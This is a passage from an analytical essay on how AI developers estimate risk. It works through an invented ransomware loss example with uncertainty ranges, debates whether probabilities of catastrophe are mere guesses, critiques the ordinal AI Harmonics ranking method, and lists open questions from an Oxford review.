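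A simple version might concern ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. AI could help them collect email addresses, write the malicious software and draft convincing messages. The figures below are invented. The experts think each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
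| Attacks per group a year | 50 | 100 | 33 to 300 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 4% | 6% | 2% to 18% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 to $400,000 |
| Total loss a year | $2 million | $6 million | $0.7 million to $54 million |

The middle estimates multiply to give the totals. The range in the last row takes more work. Each input's range runs from its middle value divided by some factor to its middle value multiplied by the same factor: 2, 3, 3 and 4 in turn. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, their logarithms add up and so do the variances of those logarithms. The factor *R* for the total therefore satisfies

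(ln *R*)² = (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 4)² = 4.82

so *R* is about 9. The total loss then runs from $6 million ÷ 9 to $6 million × 9. For inputs with other shapes, a computer can draw random values thousands of times and record the totals.

The range is much narrower than it would be if all the lowest values were combined for one end and all the highest for the other, because independent errors partly cancel. But experts' errors may not be independent. Someone who overrates AI's effect on the number of attacks may also overrate its effect on their success. If all four errors always went in the same direction, the factor would be 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72, and the range would be $83,000 to $432 million. This covariance between the errors would raise the average loss from about $15 million to about $176 million, even though the middle estimates stayed the same.

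The ratio of losses with and without AI is easier to estimate than the total loss. In the example, AI triples the loss because it doubles the number of attacks and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The number of groups and the loss per attack are the same in both columns, so they cancel out of the ratio. A developer that is very unsure how much ransomware costs can still give a useful estimate of how much worse its model makes the problem.

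Even that estimate depends on how test results relate to real crime. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and the old one solved 30%. The success rate against real firms might double, or it might hardly change if most attacks fail because an employee ignores the email. Ziosi and colleagues stress that it is hard to reproduce the vague goals and changing conditions of real tasks in tests. They also mention work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for the most expensive stages of an attack and estimate how much AI reduces their cost. If one stage accounts for 80% of an attacker's costs, AI help with the other stages can reduce the total by at most 20%.

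### Whether the probabilities are guesses

Estimates of ransomware risk can be checked against past attacks, but critics can reasonably say that any probability given for an AI-designed pandemic or a loss of control is a guess. Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this. They write that people find it hard to tell one low probability from another, that the examples in their own tables may anchor assessors' judgements, and that others may not be able to reproduce the estimates exactly.

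People can correct such guesses only very slowly from experience. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 a year, and none happens for ten years. The chance of that was 99% if they were right, and still 90% if the true annual chance was ten times higher.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that an assessor who calls a pandemic "unlikely" on a matrix has also made a judgement about probability, as has a company that releases a model because it has not reached a threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that rough estimates with stated reasons are a better basis for decisions than qualitative claims of plausibility or unexamined intuition. In the hospital example, someone who thinks criminals are more likely to use the model can change 0.1 to 0.3 and see the probability triple, which they couldn't do if the assessor had written only "unlikely".

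The reply shows that a matrix is no more accurate than numerical estimates, but the estimates may still be too poor to act on, and readers may trust them more than they should. Giving a range helps only if it covers the full uncertainty, which may span several powers of ten for an unprecedented event. A range that wide can still guide a decision if the same choice is right throughout it. If the chance of a million deaths lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected loss lies between 100 and 10,000 deaths, and a safeguard that costs $1 million and halves the risk is worth buying anywhere in that range. Abandoning the AI model, however, might be right only at the high end.

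Wisakanto and colleagues add that for global catastrophes, even probabilities far below 1% can imply large expected harms, so precision matters less than whether the danger is plausible. That is true, but the expected harm then depends heavily on a guessed probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of 500 million deaths has an expected loss of 50,000 deaths, while a 1-in-10-million chance has an expected loss of 50. If nobody has evidence to choose between those probabilities, a ranking by expected loss mostly reflects how pessimistic the estimators were.

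### Ranking harms by order alone

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid numerical severity scores, which it argues are often arbitrary. It cites evidence that curators of one incident database rate the same incident differently because information is missing. Its method asks people to rank harms by severity without saying how far apart they are.

Vei and colleagues applied it to incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. For each type of harm, a metric called AIH measures how concentrated severity is. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, and they conclude that these need attention most urgently. The ranking stayed stable when they varied the severity order and added errors to the annotations.

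AIH is a variation of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Vei and colleagues compare it with the Criticality Index, which comes from cyber risk research and averages ranks, and say that with purely ordinal data each is a linear transformation of the other. Relabelling the severity levels doesn't change the result, because converting them to ranks turns any rising sequence of numerals into 1, 2, 3 and so on. But averaging the ranks treats every step as equal, the assumption Stevens warned about.

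An index that averages positions on a severity scale depends on how many levels its designer chose. Suppose a scale has four levels, numbered 1 to 4: minor, moderate, serious and fatal. Half the incidents of harm A are minor and half are fatal, so their average position is 2.5. Of the incidents of harm B, 40% are moderate and 60% are serious, so their average is 2.6 and B ranks higher. If someone adds a level for permanent injury between serious and fatal, fatal moves to position 5. Harm A's average then rises to 3 and it overtakes harm B, although no incident has changed.

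Concentration is also different from severity, so AIH would be a poor guide to priorities. With numerical data, according to Vei and colleagues, AIH behaves like the ordinary Gini coefficient, which is zero when all the values are equal. A type of harm in which every incident killed 100 people would then score zero, lower than a type with nine trivial incidents and a single death.

The method is more clearly useful for past harms than for future ones. Reported incidents provide evidence about the people affected, whom internal company assessments can overlook. But a database of incidents can't be used to rank a catastrophe that has never happened, so the method doesn't cover the risks that capability thresholds and probability models are meant to address.

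### Open questions from the Oxford review

Wisakanto and Murray, who build these models, co-wrote the Oxford review and so helped to list what is still missing. On severity and likelihood, Ziosi and colleagues ask how models can cover enough of the ways harm could arise, including links between risks, when there is so little history to draw on. They classify this as a question on which scientists do not yet agree. They also note that the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI are underexplored.

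A developer may also have to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, customer usage records, incident reports, and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Suppose the experiments show that novices complete a task twice as often with the model, while the usage records show that its filters block 95% of requests for help with it. Multiplying the two figures would imply that the model adds little danger. But the people who get past the filters may be the most skilled and determined, so the 5% of requests that succeed may account for far more than 5% of the potential harm.

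Another question is how to present an estimate so that people can use it without losing sight of the uncertainty. One risk may involve many interacting scenarios, and the review warns against settling on a simple score too early. Exceedance curves would partly help with deaths and financial losses, but they would do little for discrimination or lost trust, which have no agreed unit.

The hardest problem may be judging a model's risks together. Under their frameworks, companies tend to decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and the review finds that rules for judging total risk are often missing or unstated. Established risk management sometimes lets an organisation accept a risk in one place if it has reduced risk at least as much elsewhere. A developer can't use ordered levels to justify that exchange, because the levels don't show whether lowering a cyber risk from "high" to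 "moderate" makes up for raising a biological one from "low" to "moderate".
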